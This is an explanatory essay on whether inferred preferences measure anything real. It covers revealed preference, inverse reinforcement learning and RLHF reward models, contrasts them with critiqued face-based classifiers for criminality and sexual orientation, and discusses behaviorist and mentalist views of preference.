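# Validity problems in inferring hidden human preferences from observed behavior

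## What does it mean to infer a preference from behavior?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases since the 1930s, under the name of revealed preference. Computer scientists infer them from sequences of actions, such as car journeys, and call the method inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). AI developers ask people which of two answers they like better and train a reward model on the replies. Each method produces a ranking or a set of numbers to represent something nobody can observe directly, which raises the question of whether the numbers measure anything real. People have asked the same question about software whose makers say it reads character from faces. That software also gives every face a score, but it has a poor record.

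A commuter drives to work every morning by the longer of two roads. The most obvious explanation is that she likes it better, perhaps for the view of the river. She may also take it out of habit, having picked it for a school run that has since ended. She may believe that the shorter road jams at eight, as it did until the council changed the lights. Or she may not know that the shorter road goes through. A log of her trips would look the same in all four cases, but only the first involves a preference for the longer road itself.

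A two-day strike on the London Underground in February 2014 created something close to an experiment on this question. It closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) followed 18,113 travel cards whose owners commuted every working morning. Among people who had made the same journey on all ten working days before the strike, those whom it disrupted were 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be on a different route a week after it ended. The estimate depends on how the economists defined disruption, and they think the true figure is near the top of that range. One traveler from Sydenham to Canary Wharf tried another station during the strike, alternated between the two routes for a while, and then settled on the new one, which had also been available before the strike.

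Switching was more common where the Tube map distorts distances most, which suggests that these people had not switched earlier because they were misinformed or ignorant about their options. Commuters on slower lines were also more likely to switch, according to a summary from the University of Cambridge. These findings don't show that the large majority who went back preferred their old route. Some presumably did, but others may just not have found a better one in two crowded days.

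### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson complained that economists said people maximize utility, meaning roughly satisfaction, but defined utility by whatever people chose. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Samuelson (1970) summarized the theory of that period as "people do what they do". So he wanted a version that observed purchases could refute.

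Samuelson proposed inferring a person's preference ranking from the choices themselves. If a shopper buys basket A when basket B would have cost no more, she reveals a preference for A over B. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, as stated in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), she should not reveal a preference for B over A on another occasion.

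Suppose that coffee costs €2 a packet this week and tea costs €1. A shopper buys basket A, four packets of coffee and two of tea, for €10. She could have afforded basket B, two packets of coffee and four of tea, which cost €8. Next week the prices swap, and she buys B for €10 when A would have cost €8. She has now chosen each basket over the other when the other was cheaper, and no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases. If coffee had instead risen to €3 in the second week while tea stayed at €1, B would still have cost €10, but A would have cost €14. Buying B would then not show that she preferred it to A, because A would have cost more than she spent.

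So two shopping trips can be enough to refute the hypothesis that someone picks the best basket she can afford. Passing the test is much weaker evidence for it. The commuter who takes the long road out of habit also passes, because she makes the same choice every day.

The Londoners who switched routes appear to violate the axiom. Before the strike they took the old route when the new one was available, and afterwards they took the new route when the old one was available. One explanation is that their tastes changed within a fortnight. Another, from Larcom and colleagues, is that they had failed to find their best route before the strike, so they weren't choosing between the two. Prices and a budget determine which baskets a shopper can afford, but a travel log doesn't show which routes a traveler had in mind. We therefore have to define which options count as available before we can infer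 a preference from a choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Samuelson's original aim in 1938 was to define preference in terms of choice and do without mental states altogether, a proposal most economists did not follow and philosophers still debate. This aim was more radical than inferring mental states from purchases.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

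Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) deals with sequences of decisions, such as the turns on a drive to work, rather than a single decision, such as what to put in a shopping basket. In a sequence, a choice that looks bad now may help later, as when a wrong-looking turn proves useful three junctions on. IRL borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

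A *state* is the decision maker's situation, which here is the junction the commuter has reached and the time of day. An *action* is something she can do there, such as turning left. The *reward function* assigns each action in each state a number for how much she values it. Her *policy* is a rule that gives the action she takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

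Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a good policy. IRL runs the other way, from the policy that someone visibly follows to the reward function behind it. The backward trip needs an extra assumption, the *behavioral model*, about how preferences turn into actions. The simplest one has the commuter always take the best action. Since people plainly don't, many researchers use the softmax rule instead:

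$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\sigma)}$$

The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/σ), and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. Q is the total discounted reward the commuter can expect if she takes this action now and continues to choose sensibly. Some versions of the rule assume that her later choices are perfect, and others that they are as random as today's. A larger σ makes her choices more random. Suppose that, at the fork, Q is two points higher for the long road than for the short one. She then takes the long road on about 88% of mornings if σ is 1, and on about 62% if σ is 4. As σ approaches zero, that share approaches 100%.

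There is less agreement about what the randomness represents than about the formula. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how economists and computer scientists arrived at the same rule separately. In the economists' version, the commuter always picks her best option, and σ covers reasons that she can see and the observer can't, such as a parcel to drop off. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate the rule by the fact that people make mistakes and have limited information. So when the commuter takes the short road on a rare morning, she has a good reason under the first interpretation and has made a mistake under the second, even though the probability of that choice is the same under both.

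Skalse and Abate also offer a case that applies to commuters. A direct train may be slightly slower than a route with several changes if the traveler makes every connection. Someone who knows that she sometimes misses connections may still take the direct train. An observer who assumes that travelers never make mistakes would conclude that she prefers slower trains.

Under the softmax rule, habit also looks like an overwhelming preference. If the commuter takes the long road every recorded morning, the best-fitting gap in Q, for any given σ, is as large as the software permits, even if the commuter is only following a routine.

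### Reward models

For many tasks nobody can write down states and rewards at all. What would be the reward function for a helpful answer to a medical question? Developers of chatbots get around this by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. They then train a reward model, usually a large neural network with a single number as its output, to score answers so that the preferred ones come out higher. A further round of training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high scores. The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the subject, gives the Bradley–Terry rule as the canonical way to turn comparisons into scores:

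$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here r is the score of an answer. The formula is the softmax rule again, with two options and σ fixed at 1.

Suppose that three in four raters prefer answer A to answer B. The rule gives this 75% when A scores 1.1 points more than B, so the model might give A 1.1 and B 0. If three in four also prefer B to a third answer, C, then C gets −1.1. The gap between A and C is now 2.2, so the rule predicts that 90% of raters will prefer A to C, though nobody has compared them. The method can therefore predict preferences for every pair from a limited number of comparisons. In practice, the network scores answers to many thousands of prompts, and training adjusts it step by step to make the recorded choices more probable.

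A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility and calls the reward model a proxy.

The prediction about A and C also leans on assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four:

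- preferences are transitive, so whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C;
- a single number captures everything that matters about an answer;
- only the difference between two scores affects the choice;
- it makes no difference which person does the rating.

The guide adds that practice often violates them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that raters may pick an answer because it is longer or sounds confident. The recorded label is then the same as if they had picked the answer for being right.

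### Copying people and serving them

How much it matters whether an inferred preference is correct depends on its use. Someone who wants to act in a driver's interest needs to know her actual preferences, while someone who wants to imitate her or forecast where she will turn tomorrow only needs to get her behavior right. Skalse and Abate treat imitation separately for this reason, because an inferred reward that misrepresents a person's intentions does no harm in imitation if it helps reproduce the person's behavior.

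Google's route planner shows how easily predicting behavior can be confused with inferring preferences. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published use of IRL that its researchers knew of. Rawat and Rust give its size as 110 million trips and 360 million parameters. The stated goal was to offer routes that reflect travelers' hidden preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. In a worldwide test, the learned scores identified a driver's exact route about 50% of the time, compared with 43% for a hand-built rule based on travel time plus penalties. The paper describes this as an improvement in route quality, where quality means agreement with the routes drivers took.

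Predicting the trips people take is a sensible goal for a map, and the gain is real. The paper notes in passing that several reward functions can produce the same trips, and that the method picks one by adding constraints. Which one it picks hardly matters for predicting trips. But the test treats a driver who takes the long road because she has never heard of the short one the same as a driver who takes it because she loves the river. A planner would be scored as correct for sending the first driver down the long road again, and as wrong for telling her about the short one. Google also recorded the trips while people had navigation running, so the software had presumably suggested some of those routes.

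Predicting what people will do under new conditions takes more than copying their past behavior. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied little, so past data offer little basis for predicting the effect of a cut. Rawat and Rust describe how a team of economists inferred car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the effects of other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would increase revenue, reduce carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off. The forecast of car sales could be accurate even if the inferred preferences were somewhat wrong. But sales figures cannot confirm that citizens are better off, because they do not measure welfare.

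### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't see, and they have terms for the ways this can go wrong. A *construct* is the unobserved attribute that a measurement is meant to capture. For the commuter, the construct might be love of scenery, expressed as the number of extra minutes she would drive for a view.

*Reliability* is the extent to which repeating a measurement under the same conditions gives the same result. If someone's trips in March imply that a river view is worth seven extra minutes to her, and her trips in April imply the same, the measurement is reliable. *Construct validity* is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure. The seven-minute estimate lacks construct validity if she takes the river road only because she has never noticed the shorter one. Reliability doesn't rule out this error and may even mislead,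 because a stronger habit makes the estimate more stable.

A measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with different measures of the same construct. A researcher could ask the commuter how much she cares about views, or check whether she pays extra for a hotel room that faces the sea. If the results agree with what her driving suggests, the case that she really loves scenery is stronger. The measures have to differ in kind, because a second log of the same commute would agree with the first without strengthening that case.

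### Three questions that people run together

*Identifiability* is whether unlimited data of a given kind would rule out all but one explanation. Suppose a commuter takes the long road every morning, either for the scenery or out of habit. Observing a thousand more ordinary mornings would not show which. The two explanations are *observationally equivalent* on that evidence, meaning that they predict exactly the same behavior. Other evidence might separate them, such as which road she chooses after a week of roadworks has forced her onto the short one.

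A separate problem is that the behavioral model may be wrong. An analyst could assume that the commuter knows every road and its traffic, and that she never acts from habit. These assumptions might well leave only one explanation, that she likes the view, but it would be wrong if the assumptions were. This mismatch between the assumed behavioral model and how people really choose is called *misspecification*. More data doesn't correct the mistake and only makes the analyst more confident in it. Skalse and Abate discuss both problems together and expect neither ever to disappear completely, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

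A third question is whether the construct exists. The commuter may not have a settled value for a river view, though the other two questions presuppose one. She may never have weighed views against minutes, and if a researcher asks, she may make up a figure on the spot. The methods return a number either way, so the researcher can't tell from the number whether this has happened. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, for example, two answers get equal scores if raters find them equally good, if half the raters love one and half love the other, or if every rater has no opinion and flips a coin.

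## How do systems that claim to read character from faces go wrong?

Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face or body, goes back at least to ancient Mesopotamia. It largely fell out of favor after the defeat of the Nazis, who had made it part of their ideology, but machine learning has revived it. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) examines recent studies that use software to predict a person's sexuality, politics, personality or criminal tendencies from a photograph. These systems have the same basic form as preference inference, with a photograph in place of a record of choices. Criticism of two of the studies, along with follow-up work, shows fairly precisely how such systems go wrong.

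### Criminality from ID photos

Wu and Zhang (2016), two computer scientists, tested whether a computer could tell criminals from other people by their faces. Their paper now opens with a reply to critics called *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*. They collected ID photos of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with a beard or a visible scar. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 came from published lists of wanted suspects and the rest from a city police department. The 1,126 "non-criminals" came from the internet. Wu and Zhang cropped each photo to the face, shrank it to 80 by 80 gray pixels and evened out the brightness. Then they trained four kinds of classifier, each time holding back a tenth of the photos for testing. The best one, a neural network, put 89.5% of the faces in the right group, compared with the 61% it would have scored by guessing "non-criminal"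 every time.

They also found that the criminals' upper lips were on average 23% more curved than the other group's, and that the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 20% smaller. As a check, they retrained the classifiers on randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. They concluded that only an intrinsic difference between the two groups could explain the original result.

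The check shows that the two sets of photos differ, but it can't show that crime is the reason. In their reply, Wu and Zhang explain that the criminals' pictures were government-issued, while organizations such as real estate companies and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites. A man posing for future clients has a reason to look pleasant, which changes his lips and the corners of his mouth. Some Western readers saw hints of a smile in the composite non-criminal faces. Wu and Zhang's Chinese colleagues saw no smile but found those faces somewhat more relaxed. Critics also noticed white collars on the non-criminals in the published samples. Wu and Zhang answer that they cropped out the clothes before training, which seems fair. But they concede that they could not control for social class and expect that accuracy would drop if they did.

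The labels can also be wrong, since a wanted man may turn out to be innocent. Wu and Zhang say that taking convictions at face value was "a serious oversight" on their part. The psychologist Alexander Todorov notes in Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* that people tend to give harsher sentences to defendants who look untrustworthy. If that prejudice extends to verdicts, a classifier trained on convictions will partly learn which faces courts distrust.

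Wu and Zhang oppose any practical use of their classifier, and their own calculation shows it would be useless to the police. They put China's crime rate at 0.36% and the classifier's false alarm rate at 7%. Among 10,000 men, 36 would be criminals. The classifier would catch 32 of them but also flag about 697 other men, so a flagged man would have a 4.4% chance of being a criminal.

In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov place this kind of work in a long history of scientific racism. They argue that each era restates the old prejudice using its newest methods: once anthropology, later genetics and statistics, and now deep learning.

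### Sexual orientation from dating profiles

The better-known study, published by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski in 2018, used 35,326 photos from public profiles on a US dating site, all of white people who described themselves as gay or straight. A neural network built to recognize the same person in different pictures turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simpler statistical model learned which numbers went with which orientation. Given one photo each of a gay man and a straight man, the model correctly identified which was gay 81% of the time. For women, it was right 71% of the time. With five photos of each person, its accuracy rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges working from single photos were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

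Picking the right person out of a pair is easier than finding a minority in a crowd. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's long reply to their critics, gives the example of 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay. The 100 men with the highest scores would include 47 of the 70, compared with seven in a random draw of 100, but the other 53 would be straight.

Wang and Kosinski thought the gay men's faces looked more feminine than the straight men's, and the lesbians' more masculine than the straight women's. They linked this to prenatal hormone theory, which attributes same-sex attraction to unusual levels of male hormones in the womb. According to Andrews and colleagues, Wang and Kosinski claimed "strong support" for the theory in an early version of the paper and called the results consistent with it in the published version.

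A more mundane explanation is that gay and straight people present themselves differently. For *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions. They imagined pairs of women, one of them a lesbian, and guessed that whoever wore eyeshadow was straight, flipping a coin if both or neither did. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about makeup, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised the accuracy to 70%, one point short of the neural network. Guessing from height, which people can't choose, was right 51% of the time.

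They also suspected that camera angle affected the results. A photo taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller, and they thought straight men tend to take selfies from that angle. If so, straight men's jaws would look bigger in the photos even if they weren't. However, the people who answered the survey weren't the people in the photos, so the survey shows only that presentation could account for the accuracy.

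For his master's thesis, *A Replication Study*, John Leuner (2018) repeated the study with 20,910 dating photos from several countries. He confirmed that sexual orientation can be predicted from the photos, with 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women from one picture. Some of his results count against the critics. Among men, balancing the groups for facial hair or for glasses hardly changed the accuracy, and the angle of the head was only weakly related to orientation. He also ran his models on the critics' own selfies, in which each of them had posed once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay. None of the models' predictions changed between the two poses, although there were only six photos.

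Leuner's other results cast doubt on the idea that the cue is anatomy. When he blurred each photo to five by five pixels, a model could still pick the right person 63% of the time for men and 72% for women, which was as accurate as a model that used the positions of the facial features. The outline of the face was among the weakest predictors in his study, although it had been one of the best in the original. His sample was younger and more mixed, which may explain part of the reversal, but an effect of hormones on bone should vary less between samples.

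Dawei Wang went further in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022) by covering the faces. An algorithm still classified people's sexual orientation better than chance when only a thin border of background was visible. It could also do so from three numbers, the overall brightness of the red, green and blue in a blurred picture. Gay men had uploaded brighter images. Kosinski and Wang had argued from heatmaps that their own classifier ignored the background.

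They nevertheless list both studies as successful replications. That is accurate if the claim is that dating photos reveal orientation. The studies give less support to the claim that the shape of the face reveals it, because Leuner leaves the cause open and Dawei Wang attributes much of the signal to how people chose to present themselves. The original data are also still in dispute. In the blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman passed on an anonymous reanalysis in which accuracy fell below 57% after the reanalysts reshuffled the shared data. Gelman had not checked the reanalysis, and the shared files contain added noise, so the result is hard to interpret.

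### Personality and emotion

Kachur and colleagues asked volunteers to upload photos of themselves and fill in a questionnaire on the Big Five, the broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality. They then trained a neural network to predict the answers from the photos. According to Andrews and colleagues, Kachur's team took the network's success as confirmation that personality is related to facial appearance and suggested that the link might be biological. But the volunteers chose their own photos, and someone who thinks of herself as outgoing may well choose one in which she looks outgoing.

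Commercial products are less cautious. *When AI Looks Into Your Face, It Spits Out Dangerous Nonsense*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, describes what happened when a critic gave an app one selfie with a neutral expression. The app classed him as a bear, interpreted his broad jaw as a sign of long-term commitment and compared his face with those of Dwight Eisenhower and Adele.

A face can also predict how someone's life goes without revealing anything about character, because other people react to it. Dominant-looking cadets tend to reach higher ranks and trustworthy-looking borrowers get cheaper loans, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Reading Faces Is a Dangerous Game*. Competent-looking chief executives are more likely to be highly paid, although they aren't necessarily better at the job. So if a score computed from portraits predicted salaries, the reason could be that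 employers judge by looks too.

One expression can go with many feelings, so programs that read emotion from faces can also go wrong, though emotion looks like a more promising target than character because feelings do move the face. Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, point out that people smile both when they are pleased to see someone and when they are uncomfortable. *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (Stark and Hutson, 2022) summarizes a 2019 research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues as concluding that nobody can judge emotion just by looking at a face. A program that labels a smile "happy" may detect the smile correctly and still be wrong about the feeling.

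### Six failures

Andrews and colleagues dispute how these classifiers' results are interpreted. They don't dispute that the classifiers are accurate or that they work on new photos from the same source. Regularities in real data come partly from the world and partly from how people gathered and labeled the data, and a flexible classifier will find both kinds. None of the studies they examined established construct validity. The objections to trait reading come down to six failures.

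1. The label stands for something other than the trait. Kabir and colleagues trained a network to sort faces into normal, drug-addicted, autistic and criminal, and reported 89.5% accuracy. They did not say how they had labeled the pictures, and Andrews and colleagues think they simply used the results of web searches. All the "autistic" people in the published samples appear to have chromosomal disorders, which change the face in ways that autism doesn't. In another case, a team led by Lou Safra trained software to imitate people's ratings of how trustworthy faces look and applied it to portraits painted since 1500. The ratings rose over time, and the team took this as a hint that people had come to trust each other more. As Spanton and Guest object, looking trustworthy to a modern observer is a different thing from trusting one's neighbors.

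2. The signal comes from a confound, meaning something else that happens to differ between the groups. In 2024 Kosinski and colleagues tried to predict political views from photos while controlling for grooming, expression and posture. The predictions correlated with people's views at 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Most of the signal came from the eyebrows, nostrils, outer lip and edge of the jaw, the parts of a face whose proportions change most when the head tilts. The researchers had told the participants, who were students, to keep their chins at a right angle to their bodies. Andrews and colleagues doubt that the average 19-year-old can do this precisely, and recommend a bite bar, a device that holds the jaw still.

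3. Researchers take accuracy on held-out data for validity. Held-out data are examples that the classifier did not see in training, and testing on them is a good way to find out whether it has merely memorized. But the held-out photos normally come from the same collection as the rest. If law firms' portraits make up part of the "non-criminal" group in training, they do so in the test as well, and the classifier scores points for recognizing them. Tsuchiya and colleagues reported high accuracy for a lie detector meant for remote job interviews, on the four people who took part in the study. That says very little about a fifth.

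4. Nothing shows that the trait exists as a single attribute. Wu and Zhang gave one label to murderers, thieves, forgers and corrupt officials. When they averaged the faces in each group, the two averages looked almost the same, so they divided the criminal faces into four subtypes and concluded that criminals vary more in appearance than other people. It is simpler to suppose that "criminal" is a legal category with no single disposition behind it. Sexual orientation is a less artificial category, but the boundaries still depend on the question. In the survey by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, about 6% of people called themselves homosexual, gay or lesbian, while 10% of the men and 20% of the women reported some attraction to their own sex. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, argue more generally that researchers who try to measure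 such things with laboratory precision strip away the social context that gives them their meaning.

5. No causal account links the trait to the signal. The Greek physician Galen already complained that physiognomists called a man with a hairy chest irascible without saying why. In the 18th century Georg Christoph Lichtenberg asked whether, if a flat nose meant schadenfreude, pressing a man's nose flat would make him feel it. Wang and Kosinski did offer a cause, prenatal hormones. But a classifier's accuracy can't confirm that cause when eyeshadow and camera angle would also produce it. It would take biological evidence about the mechanism itself.

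6. Researchers or companies try many traits and report the hits. If someone tests 20 useless predictors and accepts any result that chance would produce only one time in 20, the odds are about two in three that at least one will pass. Kosinski and Wang say that their project began by accident, as they browsed volunteers' photos for clues to personality in the background, and that they soon found they could infer traits from political views to sexual orientation. Luck is not a plausible explanation of the orientation result, because two other researchers have repeated it with new photos. It is a more serious worry with weak correlations, and with products whose makers don't publish their misses. One tool marketed to defense contractors supposedly detects pedophilia, terrorism and bingo playing.

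### What the defenders get right

Defenders of these systems first reply that the predictions work. For sexual orientation they have a good deal of evidence, some of it from human judges. According to *Evidence for the absence of stimulus quality differences*, roughly 22 articles since 2007 have reported that people can guess orientation from faces significantly better than chance. Critics answer that guesses drop to chance when researchers control the lighting, pose and makeup, and the two sides still disagree about how to interpret those experiments. But hardly anyone claims that ordinary self-posted photos contain no information about orientation. Even Sublime (2024), who strongly opposes these systems in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that the correlations are real.

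The second reply is that prediction doesn't require a theory. Kosinski and Wang say they meant to warn gay people about a threat to their privacy, and that the threat is much the same even if grooming explains everything. This seems right, because a government that persecutes gay men doesn't need to know whether the software relied on the shape of a jaw or a pair of glasses. Dawei Wang's results strengthen the warning, because they suggest that blurring or masking a photo won't protect the person in it.

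The objection that nobody understands the cause matters little if the goal is to guess how people on a dating site describe themselves this year, from pictures they chose. It matters more when conditions change. A model that relies on eyeshadow will fail when fashions shift, and it may fail when somebody else picks the photo. In one early study, people guessed men's orientation from online photos with 58% accuracy, but only 52% when the men's friends had posted the pictures.

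Accurate prediction also doesn't help if the label is wrong. Software that predicted convictions perfectly would predict the wrongful ones too. The people who buy these systems usually want more than a predicted label. An employer who rejects a candidate because of a "dishonest" face is acting on a belief about the candidate's character, and Andrews and colleagues argue that acting on a model's output means, in practice, accepting a causal interpretation of it.

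### Why choices are better evidence than faces

Kosinski and Wang suggest three ways character and faces could be linked. Character can shape appearance. They say women who are extraverted early in life tend to become more attractive with age. Appearance can also shape character, since good-looking people get a friendlier reception and may become more outgoing. And hormones, genes and upbringing can affect both. All three are possible, but these influences are only some of the many things that shape a face. They also mostly work over years, so becoming more honest over a few months wouldn't change the shape of someone's jaw.

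Preferences help cause choices, often directly and at once, and this is the best reason to expect preference inference to do better than trait reading. A commuter who stopped caring about the view of the river, for example, could switch to the shorter road within days. Medicine depends on the same kind of link. As Sublime points out, diseases cause symptoms, and doctors use what they know about which disease causes which symptom to decide what to ask or test next. An economist who infers a preference from a purchase also reasons from an effect to a possible cause. She may settle on the wrong cause, because habits and false beliefs produce choices too, much as several illnesses produce a fever. But she had good grounds for suspecting a preference before she looked at any data, and nobody has offered comparable grounds for connecting the curve of a man's lip with theft.

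The photo studies also suggest that these systems owe much of their success to the choices people made about their pictures. People choose their eyeshadow, glasses, beards, camera angles and which picture to upload, often based on whom they hope to attract. Leuner's results leave open the possibility that the face itself also carries some signal, but nobody has yet isolated it.

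## Is a preference a mental state or a pattern in choices?

If preferences help cause choices, the two must be distinct, but many economists deny that they are. Under *behaviorism* about preference, saying that a commuter prefers the long road means only that she takes it, or would take it, when she could take the short one. Under *mentalism*, her preference is a state of mind that helps produce the choice, and the choice is only evidence of it.

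The two views disagree about what a valid measurement would be. For a behaviorist, a preference is the pattern of choices, so a model that predicted every turn the commuter would ever take would have fully captured her preferences. A mentalist would still want to know whether she takes the long road for the view or because she has never heard of the shorter one. Even for a behaviorist, a good fit to past data isn't enough, because the pattern usually includes choices she would make in situations that haven't come up yet, and a model fitted to ordinary commutes can get those wrong.

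### The behaviorist case

Samuelson first planned to do without mental states at a time when most economists thought utility couldn't be measured. In *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, the philosopher Clarke thinks Samuelson's phrase "operationally meaningful foundations" echoes the physicist Percy Bridgman, who insisted on conclusive observations that presuppose no theory. The project didn't get rid of utility. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger version of Samuelson's axiom has the same implications for consumer demand as the preference theory Samuelson had hoped to replace. Economists later used revealed preference to construct utility functions from choices.

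The most uncompromising recent statement is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it:

- only choices count as evidence for or against an economic theory;
- two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory;
- a theory should represent choices, ideally by describing people as maximizing something.

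If the claim about equivalent theories is right, economists have no reason to ask whether the commuter acts from habit or love of scenery, unless the two explanations predict different trips. Gul and Pesendorfer exclude her mental states from economics without having to deny that they exist.

Clarke's defense is more modest. He treats the preferences in an economic model as shorthand for what people would choose, but he lets any kind of evidence bear on the model. In his example, researchers for Coca-Cola spend a year offering people mixtures of *x* cans of Coke and *y* cans of Pepsi. Each person turns out to choose whichever mixture has the higher value of

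$$a \ln x + (1-a)\ln y$$

where *a* is a number that differs from person to person. It is 2/3 for Conor and 1/4 for Rose. If they can have either four Cokes and one Pepsi or two Cokes and three Pepsis, the formula gives Conor 0.92 for the four Cokes and 0.83 for the other mixture, so he takes the four Cokes. Rose's values are 0.35 and 1.00, so she takes the three Pepsis. Repeating the experiment with a thousand people would cost too much. But suppose the researchers notice that the electrical response of someone's skin while drinking a Coke predicts *a*. They can then measure skin instead, and the model will still be purely about choices.

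Clarke also describes Adam, who would much rather rent movies than buy kitchenware but sometimes compulsively buys kitchenware that he has no use for and gets no pleasure from. A model that credits Adam with a strong liking for kitchenware may predict his shopping well. Clarke advises accepting the model when the aim is to describe how prices and taxes affect Adam's purchases, and rejecting it when the aim is to describe his psychology. This is sensible, but Clarke concedes a good deal to mentalism by agreeing with most philosophers that preferences in the everyday sense are more than patterns in choices. He defends the shorthand only for descriptive economics.

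Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, gives another reason for leaving psychology out. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long calculation, and economists have successfully applied the same theory to rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice covers all these cases as long as it makes no claim about the chooser's mental processes.

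### The mentalist case

Dietrich and List compare preferences with electrons. Physicists can't see an electron, only the trail of droplets it leaves in a cloud chamber, but they don't treat electrons as shorthand for droplets. Similarly, economists' theories could be about something other than choices, even if choices are their only evidence.

Dietrich and List's main argument appeals to ordinary scientific practice. Scientists provisionally accept that something is real if their best theory of a subject requires it, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theory. The best theories of economic choice all include something that ranks options and motivates action, and playing that role is at least a sign of being a mental state. They conclude that economists should treat preferences as real mental states.

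The proviso about doubt matters because people's rankings change with context, and they often settle for an option that is good enough. These are independent reasons to doubt that the standard theory is literally true. Dietrich and List reply that a theory can simplify its subject and still be about something real, as a physicist's model of a planet is. I think this gives good grounds for believing that something in people functions as a preference, but much weaker grounds for believing that the numbers in a particular fitted model describe it.

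The economist Amartya Sen gave an example in which choices alone don't reveal a person's motive. A dinner guest would take the largest apple at home, but out of politeness he takes the medium one from a plate of three. When only the medium and small apples are left to choose from, he takes the small one. He has chosen medium over small and small over medium, so no fixed ranking of apples fits his behavior. He may care about apples and occasions together, follow a rule of manners, or want his hosts to think well of him. Dietrich and List point out that these explanations can fit the same choices but differ on what he would tell an interviewer or do in a situation nobody has yet observed.

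Sen had argued earlier, in *Rational Fools* (1977), that people sometimes act from *commitment*, doing what they think is right even though they expect another option to leave them better off. Choices made from commitment are poor evidence of what benefits the chooser.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives a more detailed account of preference as a mental state, calling it a *total subjective comparative evaluation*. It is comparative because, unlike a wish, it ranks one option against another. It is subjective because it ranks the options as the person understands them. It is total because it covers everything the person considers relevant, including duty, so Sen's commitments count as part of the preference. The evaluation needn't be wise or carefully thought out.

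Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that economists already use a subjective notion of preference, even if some of them describe their method differently. They need one to explain voting, for example, because a voter's preferences about who wins help to explain her vote even though she never gets to choose the winner.

### Can behaviorism be rescued?

The two standard objections to behaviorism are that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, and that a pattern in choices can't cause the choices that make it up. Defenders have answers to both, and Thoma also argues that mentalism is no better off.

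The objection from beliefs applies to a commuter who takes the long road because she wrongly thinks the short one jams at eight. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that economists must consider what people believe about their options, and calls this a limited mentalism. The commuter then counts as having chosen the long road over a *jammed* short road, and her preference can still be a pattern in choices.

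Thoma needs a rule for which beliefs belong in the description, because the commuter may also believe that the short road passes a red mailbox. Her rule is to include a feature if believing the option has it would change the choice. But the obvious reason jams would change this commuter's choice and mailboxes wouldn't is that she cares about time and not about mailboxes, which looks like a preference. Thoma could reply that an experimenter can find out which features matter by varying them, without knowing why they matter.

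I think this reply is enough to defend a behavioral notion of preference, but not Gul and Pesendorfer's rule that only choices count as evidence. The economist has to find out what the commuter believes, and can't infer that from her choices without already assuming something about what she wants.

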